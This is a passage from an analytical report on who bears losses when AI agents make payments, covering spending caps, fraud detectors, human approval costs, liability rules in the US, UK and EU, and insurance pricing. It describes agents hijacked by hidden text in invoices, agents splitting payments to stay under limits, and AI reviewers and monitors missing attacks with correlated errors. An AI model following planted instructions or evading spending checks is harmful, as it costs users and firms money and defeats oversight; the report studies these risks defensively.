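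Small thefts can stay under the cap. The $3 license fees that Zscaler found would fit under almost any cap, though a payee list would stop them. Uchibeke concedes that the Open Agent Passport judges each request separately and so can miss a large theft split into small transfers. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Srivastava and Paul tested a detector that does use history, and it did better but still flagged only 53 percent of sessions in which an agent split its payments to stay under a limit. With about 30 sessions for each kind of fraud, that figure could be off by 19 percentage points either way.

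### What the rules could catch

The same detector flagged all 28 sessions in which a seller provoked repeat payments and 410 of the 411 in which the agent paid twice by accident. It flagged only 3 percent of the sessions with overcharging, because 14.6 percent of honest purchases also cost at least 15 percent more than the quoted price. A firm that wants an effective price check should therefore first negotiate fixed prices with its regular suppliers.

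Repeat charges and prices above list made up about 80 percent of the successful tricks in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. An automatic check that stopped all of these and nothing else would prevent about 80 percent of the losses from tricks like those in the benchmark, if each trick cost about the same. But careful models such as GPT-6 Astra already refuse such charges, so a firm that uses one can't expect the check to remove 80 percent of its remaining errors.

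### What the clerk adds after the software

Suppose the example firm's software removes 80 percent of bad payments, whatever their size. If p was 0.5 percent, it falls to 0.1 percent, and the break-even amount rises from $667 to $3,333. The monthly gain from approving the $20,000 payments falls from $5,800 to $1,000. The table shows the firm's monthly cost, excluding the software's price and any good payments it refuses.

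| Policy | p = 0.5% before the check | p = 0.05% before the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check and no approval | $13,150 | $1,315 |
| A person approves the $20,000 payments | $7,350 | $915 |
| Automatic check only | $2,630 | $263 |
| Automatic check, then a person approves the $20,000 payments | $1,630 | $343 |

The check alone saves more than the clerk alone in both columns. At the lower error rate, the break-even amount after the check is $33,333. The agent makes no payment that large, so adding human approval loses $80 a month. The firm's cheapest policy at that rate is to let the agent spend without approval, within limits that software enforces.

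Wrong refusals can reverse this result. If the software refuses 1 percent of good payments and each refusal costs a tenth of the payment's value, the firm loses about $2,600 a month. The check still saves money at the higher error rate, where it prevents $10,520 of losses, but it loses money at the lower rate, where it prevents $1,052. This risk is real for detectors that look for unusual behavior, since Srivastava and Paul's detector flagged 6.5 percent of honest sessions. A rule against paying the same invoice twice should make far fewer mistakes.

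The $1,000 gain also assumes that the clerk catches 60 percent of the bad payments that the software misses. She might catch fewer, because the software already stops easy cases, such as obvious duplicates, and misses harder ones, such as convincing false invoices. If she would catch 70 percent of the bad payments that the software stops but only 20 percent of those it misses, her overall catch rate would still be 60 percent, and having her approve the largest payments would gain only $200 a month. If she caught everything the software missed, the gain would be $1,800. A firm that tests its clerk with planted fakes should therefore use fakes that pass the automatic check.

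These averages again leave out the ruinous case, in which someone tampers with the supplier database to redirect a hundred $20,000 payments. A check that reads the same database will pass all of them. A daily cap would limit the loss, as would independently verifying changed bank details, an old accounting control that Zanolini mentions. The clerk could do that with one phone call to the supplier, instead of reviewing a hundred payments that all look correct.

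### A second AI model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read an invoice or a message, which a fixed rule can't, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's coding test, people refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

The test also provides rare evidence of how much people catch that an automated reviewer misses. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of them, or 5 percent. That is well below their overall rate, so people tended to miss the same commands as the software. If the example firm's clerk caught only 5 percent of the bad payments left after the automatic check, having the clerk approve the $20,000 payments would cost $200 a month and prevent $100 of losses.

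Other AI reviewers have done much worse. When two models searched the *APort Vault* transcripts for forbidden payments, one found 99.1 percent and the other 64.4 percent. Srivastava and Paul had a model judge agents' stated reasoning. It caught an average of 26 percent of attacks across the four kinds it could have detected, and it flagged 13.3 percent of honest sessions. A reviewer with those rates would lose money on the example firm's $500 payments. Each month, after the automatic check, it would send the clerk about 120 good payments, which would cost $240 to review, and would flag bad payments worth a total of $117 on average.

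A second model may also share the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, and using more expensive versions did not remove the correlation.

Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If n reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

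n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. These three studies did not test payment approval, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

For payments, which records the reviewers read seems to matter more than which models they run on. Zanolini found that reviewers relying on the same forged record approved the same frauds, even when they ran on leading models from different companies. Requiring approval from reviewers of at least two separate records was as safe as the best method of counting votes, and blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments instead of 7.4 percent. A firm that adds a second AI reviewer should therefore have it check a different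 record, not just use a different model.

The same applies to the clerk. If she reads the same forged invoice as the agent, she will probably approve it too. She is more useful when she calls the supplier on a number the firm already had, or knows that the warehouse is full. But even if a $10 call caught every bad payment that the software missed, it would pay for itself only on payments above $10,000.

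## Who pays when an agent spends wrongly

The break-even amounts for the example firm assume that it bears every dollar its agent loses, so the loss share, s, is 1. If the firm could pass half of each loss to a bank, a seller or the company that supplied the agent, its break-even amount would double, from $667 to $1,333. The table shows the effect of smaller loss shares. The gain is what the firm saves each month by having the clerk approve the $20,000 payments, compared with full delegation.

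| Firm's loss share | Break-even amount, p = 0.5% | Gain, p = 0.5% | Break-even amount, p = 0.05% | Gain, p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $667 | $5,800 | $6,667 | $400 |
| 0.5 | $1,333 | $2,800 | $13,333 | $100 |
| 0.25 | $2,667 | $1,300 | $26,667 | −$50 |
| 0.1 | $6,667 | $400 | $66,667 | −$140 |

Consumers make smaller payments, so reimbursement can more easily remove their reason to review purchases. Suppose a shopper catches 57 percent of bad purchases, as did Hossain's volunteers who saw the exact details, and each review costs her about 33 cents. If 0.3 percent of purchases are bad, she breaks even by reviewing a $191 purchase. Reviewing a $200 purchase, slightly below the reported average for Meta's Muse agent, is then just worthwhile. If someone else bears half of her losses, the break-even amount rises to $382, and she should let the agent make the $200 purchase without her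 approval.

### One projector, three kinds of loss

Suppose an American shopper gives an agent her credit card and asks it to buy a projector that works with her laptop for at most $500. The agent could misread the request and buy one with the wrong connector. Hidden text on a web page could send it to a fake shop. Or a seller could persuade it to pay $480 for a projector that costs $400 elsewhere.

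In each case, the card issuer pays the seller through the seller's bank and bills the shopper. If she disputes the charge, the issuer can credit her account and take the money back from the seller (a chargeback). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the seller ultimately bears the loss unless it can prove that the payment was properly authorized and authenticated. Proving this is difficult when software placed the order.

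The hardest case is the wrong connector, where the seller shipped exactly what the agent ordered. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit cards, a payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the shopper can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin expects some people to do this when they just dislike what the agent chose. In practice the seller bears the loss if the dispute succeeds. Adyen, a payment processor, notes that a misread instruction doesn't fit neatly into existing categories such as "unauthorized transaction" or "item not as described".

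The shopper has a simpler argument against the fake shop, because nothing arrived. Her issuer can try to recover the money from the shop's payment processor, which usually has to absorb the loss if the shop has vanished. Her claim is weakest for the overpriced projector, because it works and cost less than her limit. She has probably lost $80 unless the seller lied about it.

If neither the seller nor the issuer pays, the shopper can still try to claim from the agent's provider. Goodwin regards this as the main open question in American law. Courts would have to decide case by case, from what the shopper said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The shopper never said she needed enough time to make the connection, but she could argue that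 any sensible person would have assumed it.

### When an American payment counts as authorized

A shopper who pays by debit card or bank transfer has less protection. Regulation E normally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer, to as little as $50 if she reports a stolen card quickly. But if she gave someone access to her account, that person's transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank to stop them. Goodwin applies this rule to AI agents, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for lenders, warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

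Goodwin therefore considers the dispute between a user and her bank largely settled in the bank's favor. Theft by prompt injection is less clear. If hidden text makes the agent send the money, the bank can argue that the user gave the agent access. If the text makes the agent reveal her password and a thief then uses it, she can argue that she never gave the thief anything.

Banks have tried to close that gap by contract. More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that Citi's new terms let it treat a payment as authorized even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or the customer's login details leaked from the agent. Courts may not enforce such clauses, because the federal law behind Regulation E bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers.

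Whether the shopper has a contract with the seller is a separate question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A shopper therefore can't cancel a purchase just because she never saw it.

The Act does let an individual undo an error she makes when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. The drafters had mistyped orders in mind. A mistake by the shopper's own software may not count as hers, and a confirmation page that only the software reads may not count as a chance to correct it. But a seller that requires the person herself to confirm the order is safe from this claim, so the Act gives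 sellers a small incentive to ask for human approval.

Some sellers rely on their terms of service instead. The American retailer Target changed its terms on March 22, 2026, to cover purchases by an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, TechSpot reported. Under the new terms, such purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they think is unauthorized. They still have to pay if it orders the wrong item or quotes the wrong price, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*. Target can cite the clause to a card issuer in a dispute, but the clause doesn't cancel the cardholder's rights against the issuer.

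### Firms usually bear the loss

For American firms that pay by bank transfer, the main rule is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the firm have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorized it. An agent that holds the firm's credentials will normally pass the procedure, whether it is paying the right supplier or a thief.

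The firm may not recover much from the agent's provider either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major AI company's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A large firm might negotiate better terms. For a firm that can't, s is close to 1 and the example firm's $667 still applies, except where insurance pays.

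### British and European refunds

In the UK, a fraud victim has two possible ways to get a refund, and neither clearly covers a payment made by an agent that a fraudster has tricked. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova imagines a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account.

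Banks must promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorize. But a customer can consent in advance, and this owner knowingly let the agent pay invoices, so her bank can argue that she authorized the payment. She can reply that she agreed to pay her supplier, not whoever the hidden text named. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider authority to choose who gets paid. The rules don't establish which of these a customer grants when she sets up an agent.

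Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, but not larger firms. It reimburses up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. It defines the fraud as dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived software, so the owner might get neither refund.

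European Union rules also require banks to refund unauthorized payments, but generally not payments the customer authorized. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The extension would not cover a payment made on a forged supplier invoice, whether a person or an AI agent read the invoice.

British consumers who pay by credit card have another claim. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company jointly liable if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods, for items costing between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? has warned that nobody yet knows whether this protection or chargebacks will apply to purchases through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). The UK's competition regulator has also made Meta promise British users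 in its terms that it will provide Muse with "reasonable skill and care". A user whose agent made a careless mistake might therefore have a claim against Meta, though Meta warns in the same terms that actions may not turn out as intended.

The table gives the likeliest outcome in each case, before any claim against the agent's provider.

| Who pays and how | Agent misreads the order | Hidden text sends money to a thief | Seller persuades agent to overpay |
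|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer, credit card | Contested between consumer and seller | Thief's payment processor or the card issuer | Consumer |
| US consumer, debit card or transfer | Consumer | Probably consumer, if the agent itself paid | Consumer |
| US firm, bank transfer | Firm | Firm, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Firm |
| UK consumer or very small firm, transfer | Probably the customer | Contested between customer and banks | Customer |
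| UK larger firm, transfer | Firm | Firm, unless the payment counts as unauthorized | Firm |

An agent can change its user's share of a loss by choosing the payment method. If it pays from her bank account to save her 1 percent, she may lose her best chance of a refund.

### Proving what the user asked for

Much of the uncertainty over who pays comes from a lack of evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. GLEIF (2026), which runs a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that the industry mainly lacks ways to prove what an agent was authorized to do. GLEIF would benefit if payment companies bought more identity technology, but several groups without that interest also want better records.

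In September 2026, six banks published joint principles on transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The banks ask for an auditable record of what the customer requested, what authority she granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). InfoCom adds that the banks want everyone involved in a purchase to help resolve disputes, and that merchants fear chargebacks for mistakes they could not have prevented. The banks have promised another paper on how to apply the principles. Visa already requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, according to Goodwin. A provider that complies can probably avoid Visa's fines, but its customers may still make claims against it.

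The banks' rule is that liability should fall where the error arose. This works for the fake shop if the agent followed hidden text it should have ignored. It works less well for the wrong connector. If the shopper asked for "a projector for my laptop" without saying which laptop, she and the provider could each blame the other, and even a complete record of the conversation would not settle who was right.

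American Express has tried to draw that line in its planned protection for agent errors, announced in April 2026. According to *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover charges on eligible US cards when a registered agent's purchase differs from the intent the cardholder authenticated. The cardholder must first try to return the item. The company may refuse claims over subjective requests, such as for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Under these terms, it would probably pay for the wrong connector if the shopper had named the right one, but not for the $80 overpayment, which stayed within her limit.

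For errors American Express covers, the cardholder's s would fall almost to zero, so she would have little reason to check the cart. American Express would bear the loss instead and try to reduce it by controlling which agents may register. It wants agents to buy only after the cardholder explicitly approves an intent, which delegates spending within limits but doesn't require her to approve the payment itself. The protection had not yet launched when American Express published those terms, so there was no claims data for judging whether covering agents' errors is profitable.

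### How approval itself moves the loss

In the break-even rule, s is the same whether or not a person approves the payment. But a tap on "accept" is evidence in a dispute. Media Drum World warns Muse users that if they approve a wrong order, they may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs.

Let s₀ be the decider's loss share without approval and s₁ the share with it. Approval pays for itself when

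p·k·V·[s₀ − (1 − q)·s₁] > c.

If s₀ and s₁ are equal, this is the original rule. Suppose a customer would bear half of the losses from an agent's errors if she hadn't approved the purchases and all of them if she had. With the example firm's numbers at p = 0.5%, her break-even amount is $4,000 instead of $1,333. If she catches fewer than half of the errors, she loses more by approving payments than by leaving the agent alone. That would have been true of most of the reviewers in the studies of coding agents and hijacked assistants.

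For British victims of transfer fraud, approval could have the opposite effect. If the owner in Abbasova's example had read the forged invoice and approved it herself, the fraudster would have deceived a person, and her case would fit the reimbursement scheme much better. If her share of the loss fell from 1 to 0 as a result, approval would pay for itself above $400 on the same assumptions, even if she never caught a forgery, because the banks would cover the losses.

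A provider has another reason to ask for approval, because the user does the work. If the provider would otherwise bear half the losses from bad purchases, it can avoid them by having users press a button, whether or not they look at what they are buying. Provider liability could then lead to many approvals that catch few errors, unless the law kept the provider responsible for errors that users had approved.

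### If providers or banks had to pay

American officials have not agreed on who should bear these losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that AI developers should be liable for what they build. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that a nominee for a senior Treasury post declined in November 2026 to take a position on rogue agents in bank accounts. At the panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reports a New York enforcement attorney's warning that terms of service might not fully protect providers from product liability claims. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October 2026, targets agents that hack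 computer systems, so it would do little about a misread order.

Providers and banks that face more liability could respond by requiring approval, and a few already favor it. Meta says Muse needs the user's approval to complete a purchase. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank is working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorizes money leaving an account. Goodwin advises providers to pause for confirmation when the merchant or the amount is unusual. It adds that making users consent to each seller's terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. Neither Meta nor Bank of America was responding to a new liability law, so these examples show only that both find approval acceptable.

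The evidence that banks would refuse agents looks stronger, because several already have. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each announced or confirmed that they block outside agents from acting in customer accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo allows agents but makes the customer responsible for everything the agents do. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, argues that agents are far too vulnerable to prompt injection to be given access.

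But these banks refused agents while claiming that customers would bear the losses. If liability were their only concern, they could have done what Wells Fargo did. They may doubt that their terms would be enforceable, or fear angry customers. They also have deposits to protect, because agents could move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1 percent to alternatives that pay 3.3 percent or more. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. IBTimes UK found no proof of widespread unauthorized transfers in the reports that accompanied the bans. More liability would probably make banks more reluctant, but the October bans can't show by how much.

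Sellers might refuse agents too. Davis Wright Tremaine predicts that without an accepted way to prove authorization, merchants will apply their existing fraud controls and block agents' purchases. Amazon already blocks Muse, though it also has its own shopping service to protect.

There is little direct evidence on fees. JPMorgan earlier moved to charge companies that collect customers' account data, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*, and US regulators are reconsidering whether banks may charge for that access. Those charges are for data, not for the risk of bad payments. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Meta offers Muse users free coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems.

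A provider might cover ordinary purchases for free because the expected losses are small. If 0.03 to 0.3 percent of a careful model's purchases are bad and nothing is recoverable, full liability for a $200 purchase costs the provider 6 to 60 cents on average. Absorbing that cost or adding it to the price would be easier than persuading a customer to check every cart. For a $20,000 order, the average cost rises to between $6 and $60, so the provider would have much more reason to ask the customer first.

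## How insurers price an agent's authority to spend

A firm that can't pass its agent's losses to a bank, a seller or a provider can try to insure against them. Insurance lowers the firm's loss share, s, which gives the firm less reason to have a person approve payments. An insurer can restore that reason by charging less when a person approves large payments, or by refusing to cover payments that nobody approved.

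### How a premium is built

An insurer sets a premium to cover the claims it expects to pay, its expenses, and the risk that claims turn out higher than expected. Suppose the example firm insures its agent's bad payments with a $1,000 deductible, the part of each loss the firm bears itself. At p = 0.5%, one $20,000 payment goes wrong every two months on average. The insurer pays $19,000 each time, or $9,500 a month, and nothing for the smaller payments. If expenses add $3,000 and the charge for risk adds $2,500, the premium is $15,000 a month. Without insurance or approval, the firm would lose an average of $13,150 a month, so the insurance makes sense only if the firm fears a loss it couldn't survive.

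The insurer's charge for uncertainty depends on whether losses happen separately or together. If the hundred large payments go wrong independently, monthly claims have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary around the average) of about $13,400. If the risk is instead that someone tampers with the supplier database, the ruinous case described earlier, the average barely changes but the standard deviation rises to about $141,000.

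Insurers usually price commercial risk from past claims, equipment records and operating controls, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*. There are few past claims for AI agents. An insurer needs nearly 400 claims to estimate a claim rate to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the example firm would produce about six a year. Sixty-four similar firms could supply enough in a year, but only if they kept using the same models. Error rates differ so much between models that one software update could make a year of claims data nearly useless.

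An insurer may learn little even from a past claim. Writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li says that agents leave thin audit trails and can behave differently when given the same task. An investigator may therefore be unable to reconstruct why an agent made a payment.

Insurers worry most about many policyholders using the same model. The formula for AI reviewers with correlated errors also applies here. If policyholders' losses have a correlation of 0.01, a thousand policyholders spread the insurer's risk only as well as 91 independent ones would, and adding more can never spread it better than 100 independent ones would. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider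 that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

For an insurer, an agent's spending has one advantage over other AI risks, because a hard cap limits the loss. The AI losses CSIS lists range from C$812, for a chatbot's false answer about an airline's refunds, to $1.5 billion, for a copyright settlement. If an agent can pay out at most $2.63 million a month, the loss in a month can't exceed that, unless the agent can also make commitments for the firm by email, as the one in the Davos case did.

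### Authority as a rating variable

In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes that insurers base premiums mainly on what an agent is permitted to do, including starting financial transactions, rather than on the customer's revenue. The insurer would list the agent's permissions and transaction volume, then assess controls such as approval steps, restricted access and logging. It would estimate the cost of specific scenarios from similar claims in older kinds of insurance, and check how many of its customers depend on the same provider.

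An insurer's expected claims depend heavily on which invoices the agent is allowed to pay. If the example firm's agent can pay only the $20 and $500 invoices, an insurer expects almost no claims on a policy with a $1,000 deductible. If the agent can also pay the $20,000 invoices, expected claims rise to $9,500 a month, even though the firm's revenue hasn't changed.

Human approval should lower the premium, but the size of the discount depends on how many bad payments the approver catches. A clerk who catches 60 percent of them cuts expected claims from $9,500 to $3,800, while one who catches 5 percent cuts them only to $9,025. An insurer that gave both the same discount would lose money on the second.

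Zhu also proposes sample policy clauses but gives no rates for them. One requires "documented human confirmation or equivalent approved control" for material transactions, so an automatic check might satisfy it. Another requires the customer to tell the insurer if it removes approval steps or substantially increases the agent's transaction volume. A third makes claim payments conditional on the customer keeping relevant records, including approvals, where they are reasonably available. Zhu advises against cancelling cover over trivial lapses.

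Underwriters' current practice is less detailed. CSIS reports that Beazley, a British insurer, asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and that Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring its performance. But CSIS also describes a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey that found insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks. An insurer that doesn't ask about agents can't offer a firm better terms for having people approve the agents' payments.

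It also risks adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have p at 0.5% and the other half, the careful firms, have p at 0.05%, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Average expected claims are $5,225 a month, 5.5 times those of a careful firm. If the price reflects that average, careful firms have good reason to leave, and the insurer must then raise its price for the rest.

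The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers, and more than two-thirds said they would accept premiums at least 10 percent higher for explicit cover of generative AI. At the lower error rate, a 10 percent increase would cover the example firm's expected claims only if the firm already paid at least $114,000 a year for insurance. At the higher rate, it would need to pay at least $1.14 million already.

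### Silent cover, exclusions and affirmative cover

Most business policies predate AI agents. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may provide silent cover, meaning the insurer could have to pay claims for a risk it never charged for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The AIUC report calls this exposure "largely unpriced" and argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated.

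AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if firms stop trusting their old policies. AIUC's co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would find it easier to sell agents to businesses that could insure them. Another co-author, Kalinich, works for Aon, which arranges insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that one AIUC founder was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has quantified the risk.

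The cyber insurer QBE calls AI a "risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and says its policies still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE sells cyber policies, so it has a reason to call them adequate. Its description fits a thief who uses AI to steal passwords better than an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake.

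Insurers have also been preparing to exclude AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among those that have filed exclusions with American state regulators, and CSIS, citing The Information, reports that regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites an approval rate of over 41 percent, with fewer than 1 percent disapproved. The two counts may cover different filings, or many filings in the second may still have been pending. Insurers won't necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so, and a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) expects some insurers to hesitate because broad exclusions make policies harder to sell.

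The best-known AI exclusions matter little for payments. Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO) have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, but only for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. A firm that sends $20,000 to a thief has suffered none of these. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is broader and applies to policies covering directors' liability and professional errors, so it could matter if shareholders or clients sued over a loss. CSIS reports that in July 2026 ISO was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

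A smaller group of insurers offers affirmative cover, meaning the policy expressly covers specified AI losses. The table draws on CSIS, Zhu, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Insurer | What it covers | Published limit or launch |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard | Up to $50 million |
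| Armilla | Liability when AI underperforms, makes critical errors or invents facts | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI tool that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Since 2018 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Lawsuits against small businesses over their use of AI | March 2026 |
| CFC | Explicit AI wording across seven existing products | June 2026 |

Liability insurance pays when somebody else makes a claim against the policyholder. The example firm has lost its own money, so it would benefit from AIUC's or Armilla's liability cover mainly if its agent's provider had that cover and owed the firm compensation. Contracts often limit this compensation. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at the fees from the previous twelve months, so a firm paying $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if OpenAI's insurance policy had a higher limit.

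A performance guarantee avoids arguments about fault, but it can leave a loss uncovered. If a provider guarantees that no more than one payment in 2,000 will be bad, an agent could stay below that rate and still send $20,000 to a thief.

Other counts of the market seem to conflict with AIUC's 90 percent because they measure coverage differently. AIUC's figure is a share of exposure, so one large old policy can outweigh several new products. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including 14 products designed or adapted for AI. Among the 461 combinations with a public position, 52.7 percent were affirmative, 27.5 percent silent and 19.7 percent excluded. They counted a risk as covered if the marketing named it, and they describe the result as an upper bound. A Geneva Association table reproduced by CSIS marks 90 of 112 combinations of AI risks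 and insurance lines as excluded. It covers eight ordinary lines, and most of those were never meant for most of the risks, just as employment policies don't cover patent claims whether or not AI is involved.

### When the agent had permission to pay

Insurance against theft of a firm's own money normally comes from a crime policy or the crime section of a cyber policy. CSIS writes that covering the loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most enterprises do not carry. For firms without one, s stays at 1 unless the crime section of a cyber policy pays.

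Cyber coverage typically depends on terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* notes that an agent may start with valid credentials and permission to be in the system. If the example firm's agent pays an invoice twice, nobody has broken in or stolen anything. Morgan Lewis suggests that coverage may differ when a system makes a poor decision within its authority, and Claims Journal reports that some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent acting as designed as a non-cyber event. The firm would probably bear the second payment itself.

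A thief who uses hidden text to make an agent pay him may not have gained unauthorized access, because he only wrote something for the agent to read. One of Zhu's sample clauses would prevent an insurer from refusing such a claim solely for that reason. Leung and colleagues say it is similarly unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under crime insurance policies. CSIS says some customers also need to check how their policy defines "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude the agent.

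As with Britain's reimbursement scheme, human approval might help with such a claim, because deceiving a clerk is closer to the fraud that crime insurers already know. But it wouldn't remove every dispute. Criminals posing as executives on a video call persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million, and Rosanes writes that insurers and policyholders would still be likely to argue over whether such a transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

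A seller who persuades an agent to overpay for a real projector has probably not committed a crime or breached a system, so neither policy is likely to pay.

Insurers are changing cover at renewal, sometimes without adding an obvious AI exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that they may instead narrow definitions, revise base policy forms or add application questions. Fenwick still considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, because many insurers treat AI-assisted break-ins and fraud as ordinary cyber losses.

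### What a $1,000 deductible does to approval

Without insurance, the example firm gains $5,800 a month at p = 0.5% by having the clerk approve the hundred $20,000 payments. With a $1,000 deductible, the clerk still prevents $6,000 of losses, but the insurer would have paid $5,700 of that. The firm saves $300 in deductibles and spends $200 on reviews, so it gains $100. People take less care to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard.

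For payments larger than the deductible D, approval pays for the firm only when q·p·D > c, or

D > c / (q·p).

The right-hand side is the break-even amount without insurance. With insurance, the size of the payment no longer matters to the firm. The firm has a reason to have a person approve a payment, whether it is $20,000 or $2 million, only if its deductible is above $667 at the higher error rate or $6,667 at the lower.

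The table compares four kinds of cover. The gain is what the firm saves each month by having the clerk approve the hundred largest payments.

| Cover for the agent's payments | Gain, p = 0.5% | Gain, p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an exclusion | $5,800 | $400 |
| Losses above $1,000, no conditions | $100 | −$170 |
| The same, with a premium credit for half of the claims that approval prevents | $2,950 | $115 |
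| The same, but only if a person approved the payment | $9,600 | $780 |

When silent cover pays a claim, it works like the second row, because the insurer never asked about approval and the premium doesn't depend on it. Exclusions strengthen the case for approval because they return the loss to the firm. Affirmative cover could strengthen or weaken that case, depending on the terms. At the lower error rate, unconditional cover would lead the firm to drop its clerk, even though approval would still save the firm and the insurer a combined $400 a month.

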